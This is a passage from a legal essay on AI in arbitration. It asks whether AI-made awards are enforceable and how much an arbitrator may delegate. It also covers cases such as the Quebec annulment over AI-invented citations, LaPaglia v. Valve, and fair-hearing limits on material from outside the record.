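Partiality fits much less well. Courts have usually looked for a tie such as a friendship or shareholding, and a system that favors builders because of something in its training data has no such tie to disclose. Misconduct is somewhere in between. A system that failed to process the site diary has hardly "refused" to hear evidence in the ordinary sense, although a court might read the word broadly enough to cover it.

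A gap in review doesn't show that the decision is not an award, since courts already let honest mistakes by human arbitrators stand. Letters Blogatory makes a more modest argument from section 10, that the failings Congress listed are human failings, which is evidence that Congress had human arbitrators in mind. That argument seems right, and it does not depend on showing that review would be impossible.

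It also avoids a dispute over what AI systems can do. Evans argues that they recognize statistical patterns and cannot exercise the judgment that arbitration requires. This part of his argument is the most likely to become outdated. *Silicon Formalism* reports that GPT-5 has already outscored judges at applying settled law, and a court would not want a statute's meaning to depend on the latest test results. The blog post's author also believes that people have capacities that machines lack, but warns that including this belief in the legal argument would assume what is in dispute.

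Evans's other arguments add little to his case. He invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before finding that an agency has a power of great economic and political significance. As he acknowledges, that doctrine traditionally limits agencies. A court that confirms a $75,000 award between two willing companies is not claiming a new power to regulate the economy. In Part II of *The Silicon Arbiter* (2026), he makes a constitutional argument, citing *State v. Loomis*, where Wisconsin's highest court allowed a risk-scoring algorithm in criminal sentencing provided the judge exercised independent judgment. But a defendant facing prison has not agreed to the algorithm, and Evans accepts that the stakes differ.

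### Can the parties' agreement fill the gap?

Arbitration rests on consent, so the obvious reply to Evans is that the parties should be able to choose a machine. Szalai, in *Stranger Disputes*, concludes from the FAA's history, values, policy and text that the Act would govern and support the use of an AI arbitrator. Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby!*, also argue that the Act lets parties choose AI-driven arbitration by contract.

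Evans answers with *Hall Street*, where the Supreme Court did not let the parties add to the Act's grounds of review. He reasons that if parties cannot rewrite the grounds for annulment, they cannot rewrite the meaning of "arbitrator" either. The comparison is imperfect because *Hall Street* concerned the Act's instructions to judges, whereas the Act defers to the parties on the choice of arbitrator. If they agreed on a method of naming one, section 5 provides that "such method shall be followed". But section 5 is about how to choose an arbitrator. It doesn't obviously let the parties decide what an arbitrator is, just as they couldn't call a chess match an arbitration and demand that a judge confirm the result.

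Evans is probably right that a court applying the FAA as written should not confirm an AI-made award. The reason is simpler than his many arguments suggest. The Act assumes an arbitrator, the word meant a person in 1925, and an AI system is not a person. Whether judges would actually refuse is less certain. Letters Blogatory agrees with Evans about the text but is not confident that the textual argument would prevail, because it considers that courts have sometimes given party autonomy too much weight in order to promote arbitration.

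A refusal might not end the matter. Horton (2024) also reads the FAA as covering only adjudication by a "person", but concludes, in Evans's summary, that state law fills the gap. Each state could then decide whether to enforce AI-made awards. New York, for example, could give them the force of ordinary awards while a neighboring state banned them. The builder would then face a second problem in Singapore, where the court would have to decide for itself whether the New York decision was an award under the Convention.

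Under section 5, a court appoints an arbitrator if there is a "lapse" in naming one. If a judge decided that the AI system named in the arbitration clause could not serve, she might appoint a human the parties didn't want. Or she might conclude that the AI system was so central to the bargain that the whole clause failed. Parties who prefer one outcome should specify it in the clause.

### A plain contract instead of an award

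Nobody disputes that the builder and the company can use an AI system and then honor its decision voluntarily. They can also bind themselves in advance by contract. Evans accepts that people who agree to follow a coin, an oracle or an astrologer are contractually bound to do so, though he thinks a court cannot confirm the result as an award. The warehouse contract could therefore require the company to pay whatever sum, up to $90,000, a named system calculates from the documents. Contracts already tie prices to published indexes, even though an index is not a person.

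Expert determination is a well-established legal model for this. The parties ask a specialist to settle a defined question, such as the value of some shares, and agree to treat the answer as final. It usually works best when the question is technical and narrow. In the warehouse case, it would suit the question of what it costs to repair a defective patch of floor better than the question of who caused the defect. In *AI arbitrators*, Travers Smith recalls predicting in 2024 that automated decisions were likely to develop in highly technical areas of this kind.

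This freedom would make it harder for the builder to collect. The builder would have to sue for breach instead of asking a court to confirm an award, and the company could raise the ordinary defenses, such as fraud or the system's failure to follow the agreed method. The builder also couldn't count on the FAA to stop the company from taking the underlying dispute to court first, although a judge might still hold the company to its promise.

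The lack of an award matters most when the builder has to enforce the decision abroad. To enforce it in Singapore, the builder would first need a court judgment in New York and would then have to rely on Singapore's rules for foreign judgments. Lehmann cites a 2022 proposal by Djakhongir Saidov for a separate treaty on expert determination. Such a treaty would help only if it defined "expert" to include a machine.

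The parties can avoid much of this by putting the money aside at the start. The company could deposit the disputed $90,000 with an escrow agent, who would pay it out according to the system's result. A smart contract, a program that transfers digital assets when a set condition occurs, can do the same without an agent. Lehmann points out, though, that defendants may be unwilling or unable to lock up assets, and that the deposit may not cover the full sum. A company already withholding payment would have little reason to agree to a deposit.

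### Can a human arbitrator simply adopt the result?

Another way around the problem is to let the AI system decide but require a human arbitrator to turn its decision into an award. The closest precedent is a Mexican case that involved a crowd of people rather than an AI system. Kleros, the platform that Ast runs, draws jurors from a pool of users who each stake cryptocurrency. The jurors see the evidence and vote without meeting. Those who voted with the majority earn a fee and a share of the minority's lost stakes.

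*How to Enforce Blockchain Dispute Resolution in Court?*, by Virues, describes an arbitration clause that two people put in a lease of Mexican property on 1 September 2020. The clause named an ordinary arbitrator but instructed him to obtain a decision on the merits from Kleros. When a dispute arose, both sides presented claims and evidence. According to Maxime Chevalier's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox*, on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, the arbitrator referred the case to Kleros on 3 November 2020, and Kleros returned the decision of three jurors on 23 November. Four days later, the arbitrator issued an award in Guadalajara that incorporated the decision, which favoured the landlord. A Mexican court granted enforcement on 28 May 2021.

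The accounts differ on how open the arbitrator was. Lehmann writes that the arbitrator pretended to have reached the decision himself. According to Chevalier, the award described the Kleros process in its section on procedure, but the operative part, which contains the orders, read as if the decision were the arbitrator's alone. A judge who read the whole document could have learned how the decision was made. Virues reports that the court checked the clause and the proceedings and found that neither violated any statute, but he was writing on Kleros's blog and had been through its fellowship program.

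The case supports AI-made awards less than it first appears to. The tenant apparently did not resist. Abeer Sharma, commenting below Chevalier's article, noted that enforcement tends to be routine when nobody objects, and asked what the court would have done if the tenant had challenged the process. The award was also made and enforced in Mexico, in a dispute between two Mexican parties, so the case does not show how another country would treat the award under the Convention. A later Kluwer Arbitration Blog article, *Decentralised Justice and the New York Convention*, stresses that the court enforced the human arbitrator's award, not the jurors' ruling.

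Commentators draw opposite lessons from the Mexican arrangement. Chevalier relies on Article 19 of the Model Law, which leaves the parties free to agree on the tribunal's procedure. He argues that they could even settle their dispute by a coin toss, a chess game or a race with the arbitrator as referee, as long as this was not contrary to public policy. Lehmann calls the arrangement an evasion of the law because the arbitrator certified a result that others had reached. He argues that a signature does not turn such a result into an award, since otherwise anyone could certify anything as one.

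Lehmann's argument is stronger. Article 19 is about how a tribunal conducts the proceedings, and it presupposes that the tribunal will decide something at the end. The best reply may be Ortolani's comparison, in the Kluwer Arbitration Blog debate, to a consent award, in which a tribunal records the parties' settlement. No arbitrator decides the merits there either. But parties who settle know the terms they are accepting, whereas the builder and the company would be accepting terms that an AI system had yet to write. Lehmann adds that a settlement can circulate as an award only if proper arbitral proceedings came first.

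A clause of this kind also puts the arbitrator in a difficult position. The Mexican clause required him to "incorporate" the Kleros decision, and Chevalier asks whether that meant adopting it or weighing it like an expert's opinion. Suppose the engineer in the warehouse case has to incorporate an AI system's figure of $75,000 but concludes that the right figure is $60,000. If she awards $60,000, the builder can argue that she departed from the agreed procedure, which is a ground for annulment under the Model Law, while the company can challenge an award of $75,000 by arguing that nobody arbitrated the dispute.

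The arbitrator avoids this problem if the clause lets her reject the system's result. *Decentralised Justice and the New York Convention* recommends having the arbitrator check whether the earlier process was fair and its outcome substantively sound. Evans and Letters Blogatory both think that an AI-drafted award which a human arbitrator reviews and issues is probably compatible with the FAA. Evans requires that she exercise independent judgment over the substance, so the builder's award could still be open to challenge if she could have rejected the figure but never seriously considered doing so.

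## How much can a human arbitrator hand over to AI?

An arbitrator has to decide the case herself, a rule lawyers call the personal mandate. She can take help with reading, research and wording, but a court can annul the award if somebody else decides for her. The rule is much older than AI, and courts worked out most of its limits in disputes about human assistants.

The rule follows from the source of an arbitrator's power, which is the parties' agreement. The builder and the company in the warehouse dispute agreed on an engineer because they wanted an engineer's judgment about the floor. If she hands the file to a junior colleague and signs whatever the colleague writes, the decision comes from someone the parties never chose, checked for conflicts of interest or addressed. The German law firm Gleiss Lutz describes this feature of arbitration with the traditional Latin phrase *intuitu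 personae*, meaning that the appointment depends on who the person is. Under the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, someone who holds a delegated power cannot pass it on.

### What courts let human assistants do

Tribunals in large cases often appoint a secretary, usually a younger lawyer, who organizes the file, summarizes the submissions and sometimes drafts parts of the award. A language model can now do all of these tasks, so the cases about secretaries are the closest thing to precedent for AI-assisted and AI-drafted awards.

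Milo (2026), the assistant in one of these cases, recalls in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* that he wrote the first draft of an award for the arbitrator Peter Reynolds in 1999, when he was a trainee lawyer in South Africa. Reynolds had explained his view of the dispute to Milo and told him how to write it up, and Reynolds then restructured and edited the draft. The losing company learned about the draft from Reynolds's itemized bill and went to court, alleging misconduct. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal sided with Reynolds. The parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work, which in the court's view could include a first draft under the arbitrator's direction. The question was ultimately whether Reynolds had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

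In the leading English case, *P v Q* (2017), the chairman of a three-member tribunal meant to email the secretary for a reaction to a letter from one of the parties, but he sent the request to someone at a law firm in the case. The firm's client concluded that the secretary was doing the arbitrators' thinking. After the chairman lost his place on the tribunal for an unrelated reason, the client asked the High Court to remove the other two arbitrators for leaving too much to the chairman and the secretary. It relied on the email and on time records in which the secretary had logged more hours on certain procedural decisions than the two arbitrators had.

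Mr Justice Popplewell refused. He accepted that each arbitrator must bring an independent mind to the decision, consider both sides' arguments and work with reasonable diligence. But a secretary's job is to save the arbitrators time, so the fact that the secretary spent longer on a task than they did proves little. He did not regard asking for a secretary's opinion as delegation in itself, although he thought it better practice not to ask for one on the substance of a decision. He had already refused to order the arbitrators to hand over their messages with the secretary.

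The evidence was much stronger in the Yukos litigation. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia asked the Dutch courts to annul the awards, partly because it believed the tribunal's assistant had written much of them. The assistant had billed around 3,000 hours, far more than any of the three arbitrators. A forensic linguist hired by Russia compared the awards with other writing by the assistant and the arbitrators, and concluded that the assistant had very probably written about 70% of the sections she tested.

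A district court annulled the awards in 2016 because it found no valid agreement to arbitrate, so it did not need to rule on the assistant. The Hague Court of Appeal reversed that judgment in 2020 and rejected the argument about the assistant. It was willing to assume that he had written substantial parts of the awards, but reasoned that arbitrators may adopt an assistant's draft as their own and that evidence of who wrote the text doesn't prove who made the decision. The Dutch Supreme Court let this ruling stand in 2021.

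Taken together, these courts allow an arbitrator a great deal of help with writing an award but require her to make the decision herself. The engineer may have someone else condense the site diary, find cases on defective floors and turn her conclusions into paragraphs. She must know enough about both sides' arguments to reach her own view, and whoever drafts the award must write to support that view, or at least leave her genuinely free to reject the draft.

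This line is harder to apply to an AI-drafted award than to Milo's draft, because Reynolds formed his view before his assistant started writing. An AI system can propose an outcome before the arbitrator has reached one, and she then has to decide whether to disagree with a finished, well-written argument. *P v Q* suggests that receiving such a proposal doesn't invalidate the award, but Mr Justice Popplewell thought a careful tribunal would avoid asking its secretary for one.

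### The Quebec award with invented authorities

On 22 April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award because the arbitrator had delegated his authority to an AI tool (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, 2026). *AI in arbitration* (2026), by the German law firm Noerr, calls it the first known annulment of this kind.

Osman, a company that houses adults in need of care, claimed about CAD 1,225,000 from a Montreal health authority that is now part of the public agency Santé Québec. Osman had signed two agreements in August 2019 to provide places and wanted payment for the period before its first resident arrived. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021.

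Both sides were bound by a national agreement that ARIHQ, the association representing such homes, had negotiated with the health ministry. It gave a home that disagreed with a decision 90 days to send written notice, and the deadline could be extended only if both the authority and the association agreed in writing. ARIHQ sent its notice on 1 August 2024, about two and a half years too late. The parties had to pick a single arbitrator from a list of ten. He held a half-day hearing in July 2025 on whether the claim was out of time, and dismissed the claim on 8 August.

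ARIHQ and Osman asked the court to annul the award on two grounds, one of which was public policy. They argued that the 90-day clause changed the limitation period for breach of contract, which is three years and which Quebec's Civil Code doesn't let parties alter. Justice Sheehan rejected the argument. Even if the arbitrator had misread the Code, a court can't annul an award for an error of law, even when that law protects public policy. It considers only whether the result itself is irreconcilable with the basic principles of the legal order. This result wasn't, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a clause that gave a building contractor 120 days to give notice of a claim. The Court of Appeal had reasoned that the right to sue doesn't exist until the contractor gives notice, so the clause doesn't shorten the time for using that right.

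The other ground was that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. His award relied on an article by a Quebec legal scholar, three court decisions and an arbitration award, and mentioned other authorities only when summarizing the parties' arguments. Nobody could find the article. The three court decisions did not exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. Quebec's legal information service, SOQUIJ, confirmed that the arbitration award did not exist either. The real ruling with the closest number concerned a 30-day limit set by statute, but the arbitrator had cited the award as an example of a limit set by contract.

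Santé Québec replied that the use of AI isn't on the statutory list of grounds for annulment. The judge agreed but did not think this settled the matter, because a serious departure from the agreed procedure is on the list, and parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision from that arbitrator. He gave two further reasons why arbitrators must decide personally. Judges often discover that their first impression was wrong while writing out their reasons, so an arbitrator who doesn't do the writing may miss such a mistake. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only their own opinion.

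Santé Québec also cited Canadian immigration cases in which courts upheld decisions by officials who used a program called Chinook. The judge found these cases irrelevant. Chinook is an Excel-based tool that displays information from an applicant's file, and the evidence in those cases showed that an official had made the decision.

Santé Québec argued that the court needed an expert before it could find that the arbitrator had used AI or that the authorities were fake. Justice Sheehan applied the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. Anyone could look up the reference numbers and see that they led elsewhere. He concluded that the arbitrator had handed over his authority and given up his job of checking the result, because every authority supporting the arbitrator's own analysis was false. He annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days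 to choose a new arbitrator, who could still find that the claim was too late.

The judge limited his ruling, so it doesn't mean that every award with a wrong reference, or every award drafted with AI, should be treated the same way. A court might decide differently where the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue. It should weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award.

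Some law firms' accounts of the case overstate it. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* bases the decision on the right to be heard, but ARIHQ and Osman had withdrawn that ground at the hearing. According to Noerr and to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, inconsistent reasoning could also be enough to show that AI was used. The judge relied only on the false authorities, and the difference matters because people wrote inconsistent awards long before they had AI.

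There is no sign of an appeal. Neither Noerr's August 2026 article nor Milo's, published at the end of September, mentions one.

### Did the arbitrator really delegate his decision?

The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, has given a different account. According to Mayer Brown, he told the trade journal Global Arbitration Review that he had assessed the facts and the contract himself and drafted the award, and only then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities. He admitted he had not checked them and said he had relied on the service in good faith. The judgment doesn't discuss any such explanation.

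If the arbitrator is right, he delegated the citations but not the decision. The false citations can't show whether he is right, because one would expect them equally if an AI system wrote the whole award and he signed it, or if he wrote the award and a tool then supplied invented cases to support it. Justice Sheehan thought a finding of delegation was unavoidable once every authority had turned out to be false. But that fact shows how many citations the arbitrator failed to check, and is little evidence of who decided that the claim was late.

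The wording of the award is mixed evidence of how much the arbitrator relied on AI. The disputed passages describe what each court supposedly held, and one quotes the missing article, which goes beyond adding citations to existing sentences. So even on the arbitrator's account, the tool seems to have shaped some of the legal argument. Other passages cite no authority and argue from freedom of contract and the fact that two institutions had negotiated the deadline. Those could have come from his own earlier draft or from a language model.

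The finding that he gave up reviewing the result is better supported, because it rests on his own account. He cited five authorities as reasons for his decision without having read any of them. Under the standard in *P v Q*, an arbitrator owes the parties reasonable diligence as well as an independent mind, and looking up a reference number takes a minute or two. The judge could have annulled the award for this failure alone. That ruling would have been narrower and would not have required the judge to infer what the arbitrator was thinking.

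It is less clear whether the failure changed the outcome. Justice Sheehan thought it probably had a significant impact, since a party could reasonably believe that a proper check would have made the arbitrator reconsider. But the judge also cited a genuine Court of Appeal decision that supports notice periods like this one. An arbitrator who looked for real authorities might have found it and dismissed the claim with more confidence. However, the arbitrator had treated the deadline as a forfeiture clause, and the judge pointed out that in Quebec only a statute can create a forfeiture. The judge also mentioned another arbitrator who had decided the same issue the other way. If the arbitrator had done real research, he would at least have had to rewrite his reasoning.

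Courts elsewhere might therefore have upheld the same award. Mayer Brown explains that a challenger in England would have to show "substantial injustice", meaning that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the Quebec rule closely resembles the New York Convention's ground for awards made under an irregular procedure, and most courts applying that ground look for a substantial defect or a causal link between the defect and the award. But Noerr expects German courts to reach a result similar to Quebec's, and Mayer Brown thinks that a French court could annul an award for breach of the arbitrator's mandate if AI had effectively replaced the arbitrator.

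It is odd to ask whether delegation changed the result. If the engineer never decided the warehouse case, the builder and the company didn't get what they agreed to, even if she would have awarded the same $75,000. The question makes more sense for a lesser breach, such as careless research by an arbitrator who did decide the case. The Quebec court found the graver breach but still asked whether it changed the result, perhaps because Quebec courts ask this about every breach of procedure.

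The judge's general remarks about AI deserve less weight than his findings about the citations. He says computer programs follow a programmed logic towards a predetermined result, which fits older rule-based software better than language models. He also says AI tools add whatever users enter to their databases and may reveal it to other people. Some services do retain this data, but others promise by contract not to reuse it. An arbitrator who pastes a confidential file into a service that retains data may breach her duty of secrecy.

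His remarks on drafting matter more for future cases. He concludes that the chosen arbitrator should write the decision and not delegate it to third parties, though he allows research assistants and clerks and leaves room for AI as a drafting tool. If personal drafting became a strict requirement, Quebec would forbid what the South African and Dutch courts accepted, and most AI-drafted awards would be open to challenge there unless the parties had agreed to them. His exceptions suggest he meant only that the arbitrator must remain in control of the reasons and answer for them.

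### LaPaglia v. Valve

The best-known American challenge ended without a ruling on AI. John LaPaglia, who bought computer games through the online store Steam, brought an arbitration against its operator, Valve, accusing it of monopolizing the market and selling him a defective game. The arbitrator heard his case together with those of 22 other customers and ruled for Valve in January 2025. LaPaglia's lawyer then asked a federal court in California to annul the award in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (Morrow, 2025).

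Two of the petition's three grounds had nothing to do with AI. It argued that the arbitrator had no power to combine the cases, and that he had wrongly excluded an expert report on Valve's market share. The third ground was that he had outsourced his role to AI and so exceeded his powers under the Federal Arbitration Act. Morrow pointed to several signs:

- The hearing had lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript, but the 29-page award came 15 days after the last brief, with Christmas and New Year in between.
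- The arbitrator had said that he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos, and had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article about his aviation club.
- The award contained statements about the games industry that had no source and, according to the petition, appeared nowhere in the evidence. One was that the gaming platform Roblox had succeeded with horror elements.
- A law clerk pasted the paragraph about Roblox into ChatGPT and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. ChatGPT answered that its awkward phrasing, redundancy and overgeneralization suggested AI.

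The last item is nearly worthless as evidence. ChatGPT had no record of how the paragraph was written, so its answer could rest only on style, and a tired lawyer hurrying to catch a plane also writes awkward, repetitive prose. The clerk did not report how often ChatGPT answers such questions correctly. A fairer test would have mixed the paragraph with passages from awards the same arbitrator wrote before ChatGPT existed, and checked whether ChatGPT could pick it out. Russia lost the Yukos case even though its linguist had at least compared the disputed text with known samples of each candidate's writing.

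The statements from outside the evidence are more troubling, but they don't prove the use of AI either. According to the petition, the sentence about horror is a hallucination because Roblox is a children's game. But Roblox is a platform where users publish their own games, and horror games are popular there. The arbitrator may have known this or looked it up. Relying on facts that the parties had no chance to answer can be unfair whatever their source, and this was probably the stronger complaint.

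Valve denied there was any proof. It also told the court that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyers in the arbitration for filing a letter full of AI-fabricated citations. It noted that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that does not contain it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* traced the quotation to an annotation summarizing other cases, in an old printed volume that a legal AI company has reproduced on its website. By the petition's own reasoning, such a mistake would be a telltale sign of AI.

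The misattributed passage still illustrates the personal mandate well. It describes arbitrators who had other people examine the accounts in a dispute and adopted their conclusions without looking at the receipts themselves. That was enough for a court to set the award aside. An engineer who adopts an AI system's conclusions about the site diary without opening it would be doing much the same.

The petition also relied on *Move v. Citigroup* (2016), where a federal appeals court annulled an award because one of the three arbitrators had lied about his qualifications. Nobody could tell whether he had influenced the others, and the court did not require proof that he had. If judges took the same approach to AI, a challenger who proved that an arbitrator had delegated to AI would not have to show that this changed the result.

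In December 2025 Judge Montenegro dismissed the case without deciding any of this. LaPaglia had come to federal court on the basis that he and Valve were from different states. Jurisdiction on that basis requires a dispute worth more than $75,000, and she found that his was not. Before the dismissal, Reynolds had written in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* that no US court had yet decided whether AI authorship alone justifies annulment under the Act, and the case left that question open.

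### Other challenges

Lawyers expect more such cases. Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (July 2026) reported that practitioners were linking AI to a rise in challenges to awards. But when Milo surveyed the subject two months later, the only annulled award he named was the one in the Quebec case.

His main example is a court case, *FJL v TGO*, a South African dispute over two children's schooling. An acting judge's decision contained eleven discrepancies, including misquotations, wrong citations and a case that did not exist. On appeal in July 2026, Justice Opperman thought that AI was the most plausible explanation, certainly for the invented case. Unlike Justice Sheehan, she made no finding that the judge had used it. She sent her judgment to the legal profession's regulator so that it could investigate possible misconduct, and wrote that if a machine had really made the decision,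 this would have violated the parties' constitutional right to a fair hearing. Her restraint seems wise on that evidence. She also had less need of a finding, because the appeal did not depend on one.

### What professional guidelines say

Arbitration bodies wrote rules on delegation to AI before any court annulled an award over it. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb), a London-based professional body, published a guideline in 2025. According to the passage quoted in Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, arbitrators should not "relinquish their decision-making powers to AI" but may use it to process information more accurately and efficiently, as long as they exercise independent judgment.

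The guideline then goes further and advises tribunals not to delegate tasks such as legal analysis, research or applying the law to the facts if this "could influence procedural or substantive decisions". Taken literally, that would rule out almost all legal research with AI, since the point of research is to influence the decision. An arbitrator who asks a tool for cases on notice periods and then reads them carefully would go against the advice, although no court in the secretary cases would have objected. The advice makes more sense as a warning against accepting the tool's analysis without doing one's own.

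The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines are simpler. Arbitrators may not delegate any part of their personal mandate to AI, especially the decision, and AI may not replace their own analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence. Reynolds, writing for the center, adds that the reasoning, findings and final language must remain the arbitrator's own, and that arbitrators should disclose AI tools that materially help with drafting. This standard for wording is stricter than the one the Yukos courts applied to a human assistant.

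Rules on tribunal secretaries offer another model. The 2020 rules of the London Court of International Arbitration forbid a tribunal to delegate its decision-making to a secretary under any circumstances. The parties must approve the secretary and the tasks, and the secretary must disclose anything that could cast doubt on his or her impartiality. An arbitrator could adapt most of this to AI by telling the parties which system she plans to use and for what. Noerr recommends discussing this at the start of the case. The company could then object, for example, to a tool that the builder's lawyers had helped develop.

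The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator does much of what the CIArb guideline warns against, but only after both parties have opted in. Such guidelines are binding only if the parties or the tribunal adopt them, and Arbitration Matters argues that the parties may entrust part or even all of the decision to AI. An arbitrator who does this without telling the parties cannot cite their consent as a defense.

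### Delegation that leaves no errors

ARIHQ and Osman won because the arbitrator's tool made crude mistakes that he didn't catch. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such mistakes. That is hard because the false citations showed careless checking, and an arbitrator can check every citation, or have software do it, and still let a machine decide. Courts will tend to catch arbitrators with poor tools, who aren't necessarily those who delegate the most.

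The evidence used in the secretary cases doesn't transfer well to AI. Yukos's assistant billed thousands of hours, but using a language model leaves no such billing record. An arbitrator's own hours may look suspiciously low, but *P v Q* shows that courts give this little weight, and saving time is a legitimate reason to use AI. Stylistic analysis might one day reliably show that a machine wrote a passage, but the Dutch courts have already explained why this wouldn't be enough to prove improper delegation.

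The best evidence would be the arbitrator's working files. If the engineer's notes showed that she had settled on $75,000 before she opened the drafting tool, they would largely answer a challenge. If her only instruction to the tool was to read the file and write an award, the company would have a strong case. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a record of how they used AI, partly for their own protection. But the secrecy of deliberations, which Justice Sheehan gave as a reason against delegation, also makes it hard for a losing party to see such records. In *P v Q*, the judge refused to order disclosure even after a stray email had given one party grounds for suspicion.

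A court may then have only the award to go on. The builder and the company would receive the same award whether the engineer decided the case or rubber-stamped the AI system's draft, meaning that she signed it without judging the merits for herself. She has decided the case if she spends two days testing the draft against the site diary and ends up agreeing with all of it, but she has rubber-stamped it if she only reads the last page, sees a plausible figure and signs.

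## Does a party get a fair hearing from an AI system?

An AI system can meet some parts of the right to a fair hearing as well as a human arbitrator can. It can send notices on time and process every page a party files. But the parties must also have a chance to respond to whatever the decision is based on, and a language model draws on a great deal of information that neither party supplied. The usual safeguards against bias also work poorly for AI systems, because they are designed to detect personal ties.

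Section 33 of the English Arbitration Act 1996 requires a tribunal to act fairly and impartially and to give each party a reasonable opportunity to put its case and answer its opponent's. The New York Convention protects much the same right by allowing courts to refuse to enforce an award if a party was unable to present its case. In *Limitation on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Arbitration*, Ohnoutková (2025) interprets this ground for refusal as including the right to comment on the other side's evidence and to have the tribunal consider one's submissions.

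### Notice and the chance to present a case

Software can easily notify parties of dates and deadlines, but notice must also identify who will decide, and a product's name may not be specific enough. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes two versions of Anthropic's Claude deciding the same dispute over a charge that a customer called fraudulent. The older version ruled for the customer. The newer one agreed that the company's defense was weak, but held that the customer had the burden of proof and had not met it. One dispute can't show how often versions disagree, but a party who learns only that "Claude" will decide doesn't know which approach to prepare for.

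The legal scholar Lon Fuller thought that adjudication is distinctive because the people affected take part by offering proofs and reasoned arguments. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) points out that a machine that couldn't respond to reasons couldn't adjudicate in Fuller's sense. Current language models do respond to arguments, at least in that a better argument can change the result. Courts probably won't need to decide whether the models also understand the arguments.

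English courts require much less than understanding. The Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for several Commonwealth countries, reviewed the English cases in *RAV Bahamas Ltd and another v Therapy Beach Club Incorporated* (2021), which concerned a Bahamian statute modeled on the English Act. A tribunal must deal with every essential issue the parties raise, but a court won't annul the award because the tribunal dealt with an issue badly. The warehouse company, for example, may have a ground for challenge if the award doesn't address its argument that the builder sued too late, but not if the award rejects that argument in one unconvincing sentence. An AI system should usually pass this test if it receives the whole file.

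Ohnoutková sees a further difficulty when a party submits AI-generated evidence, because the opponent can inspect what went into the tool but not how it reached its output. This worry seems real but manageable, since nobody can directly observe a human expert's reasoning either, and the opponent can still check the output. If the company files an AI analysis of photographs of the floor, the builder can run the same photographs through another tool or send someone to measure the cracks.

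Equal treatment is harder to secure. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) notes that giving both sides the same amount of time isn't enough, and asks how to stop parties who understand AI from gaining an unfair advantage. For example, lawyers who have rehearsed a company's arguments on the provider's simulator have an edge over a builder who writes his own submission. Giving both parties access to the same simulator would not make them equally skilled.

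### Material from outside the record

An English football case shows why it matters where a tribunal gets its information. Two clubs, Fleetwood and Fylde, were arbitrating over a player who had joined Fleetwood while under contract to Fylde. Much of the case depended on whether the Football Association (FA) had adopted a rule of FIFA, the sport's world governing body, that makes a player's new club liable for compensation. After the hearing, the arbitrator emailed an FA official to ask.

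The official replied that he had been told the rule applied only to international transfers. That would have helped Fleetwood, since the transfer was between two English clubs. The arbitrator thanked him and said he would have to reconsider. Three days later he ruled against Fleetwood, without having mentioned the emails to either club. Fleetwood found out more than two months later, when the FA's solicitors sent the parties copies.

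In *Fleetwood Wanderers Ltd v AFC Fylde Ltd* (2018), Judge Halliwell of the High Court held that the arbitrator had breached section 33. Parties may assume that a tribunal will decide on the evidence and arguments they presented, and the tribunal must tell them if it wants to rely on anything else. CMS Law-Now's *Arbitrator breached duty to act fairly* (2018) reports that the court sent the award back to the arbitrator for reconsideration.

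An AI system that searches the web while deciding a case acts much like this arbitrator. A system with no web access still raises a problem, because it learned many facts about concrete, building practice and law in training. The engineer has such knowledge too, and the parties chose her partly for it. Quadrant Chambers distinguishes between an arbitrator who uses her expertise to assess the parties' evidence, which the law allows, and one who looks for evidence of her own.

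An arbitrator may use her own expertise only within limits. The Privy Council endorsed a 1985 statement by Mr Justice Bingham that an arbitrator who relies on personal experience in a specific way should say so, and that a party should not first learn of adverse points from the decision. The engineer may draw on her general experience to find an expert unconvincing. But if she thinks the floor cracked because the owner drove forklifts on it too soon, and nobody has mentioned this, she has to raise the point before she decides.

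The same rule makes sense for an AI system, but a model can't reliably identify where its own statements come from. Whoever runs it would have to check the sources independently, for example by requiring every factual statement in a draft to cite a page of the record and flagging any that doesn't.

A decision can be unexpected without being unfair. English courts ask whether the "essential building blocks" of the tribunal's reasoning were in play, even if neither side put them together in the same way. In *Weldon Plant*, a case about measuring gravel, the judge observed that construction tribunals often choose a figure between those of the parties. Suppose the builder says the floor needs no repair, the company says repairs will cost $40,000, and the system calculates $15,000 from the parties' own measurements. The company would have little ground to complain of surprise, but its complaint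 would be much stronger if the system had used a price index that nobody filed.

Legal authorities raise the same issue. The invented cases in the Quebec award were an extreme example, but relying on a real case can also be unfair if neither party had a chance to argue that it differed from theirs or was out of date. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Can AI-Assisted Arbitral Awards Survive Enforcement Under the New York Convention?* argues that arguments, authorities or inferences that AI supplies could breach the Convention's right to be heard.

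### When does a surprise undo the award?

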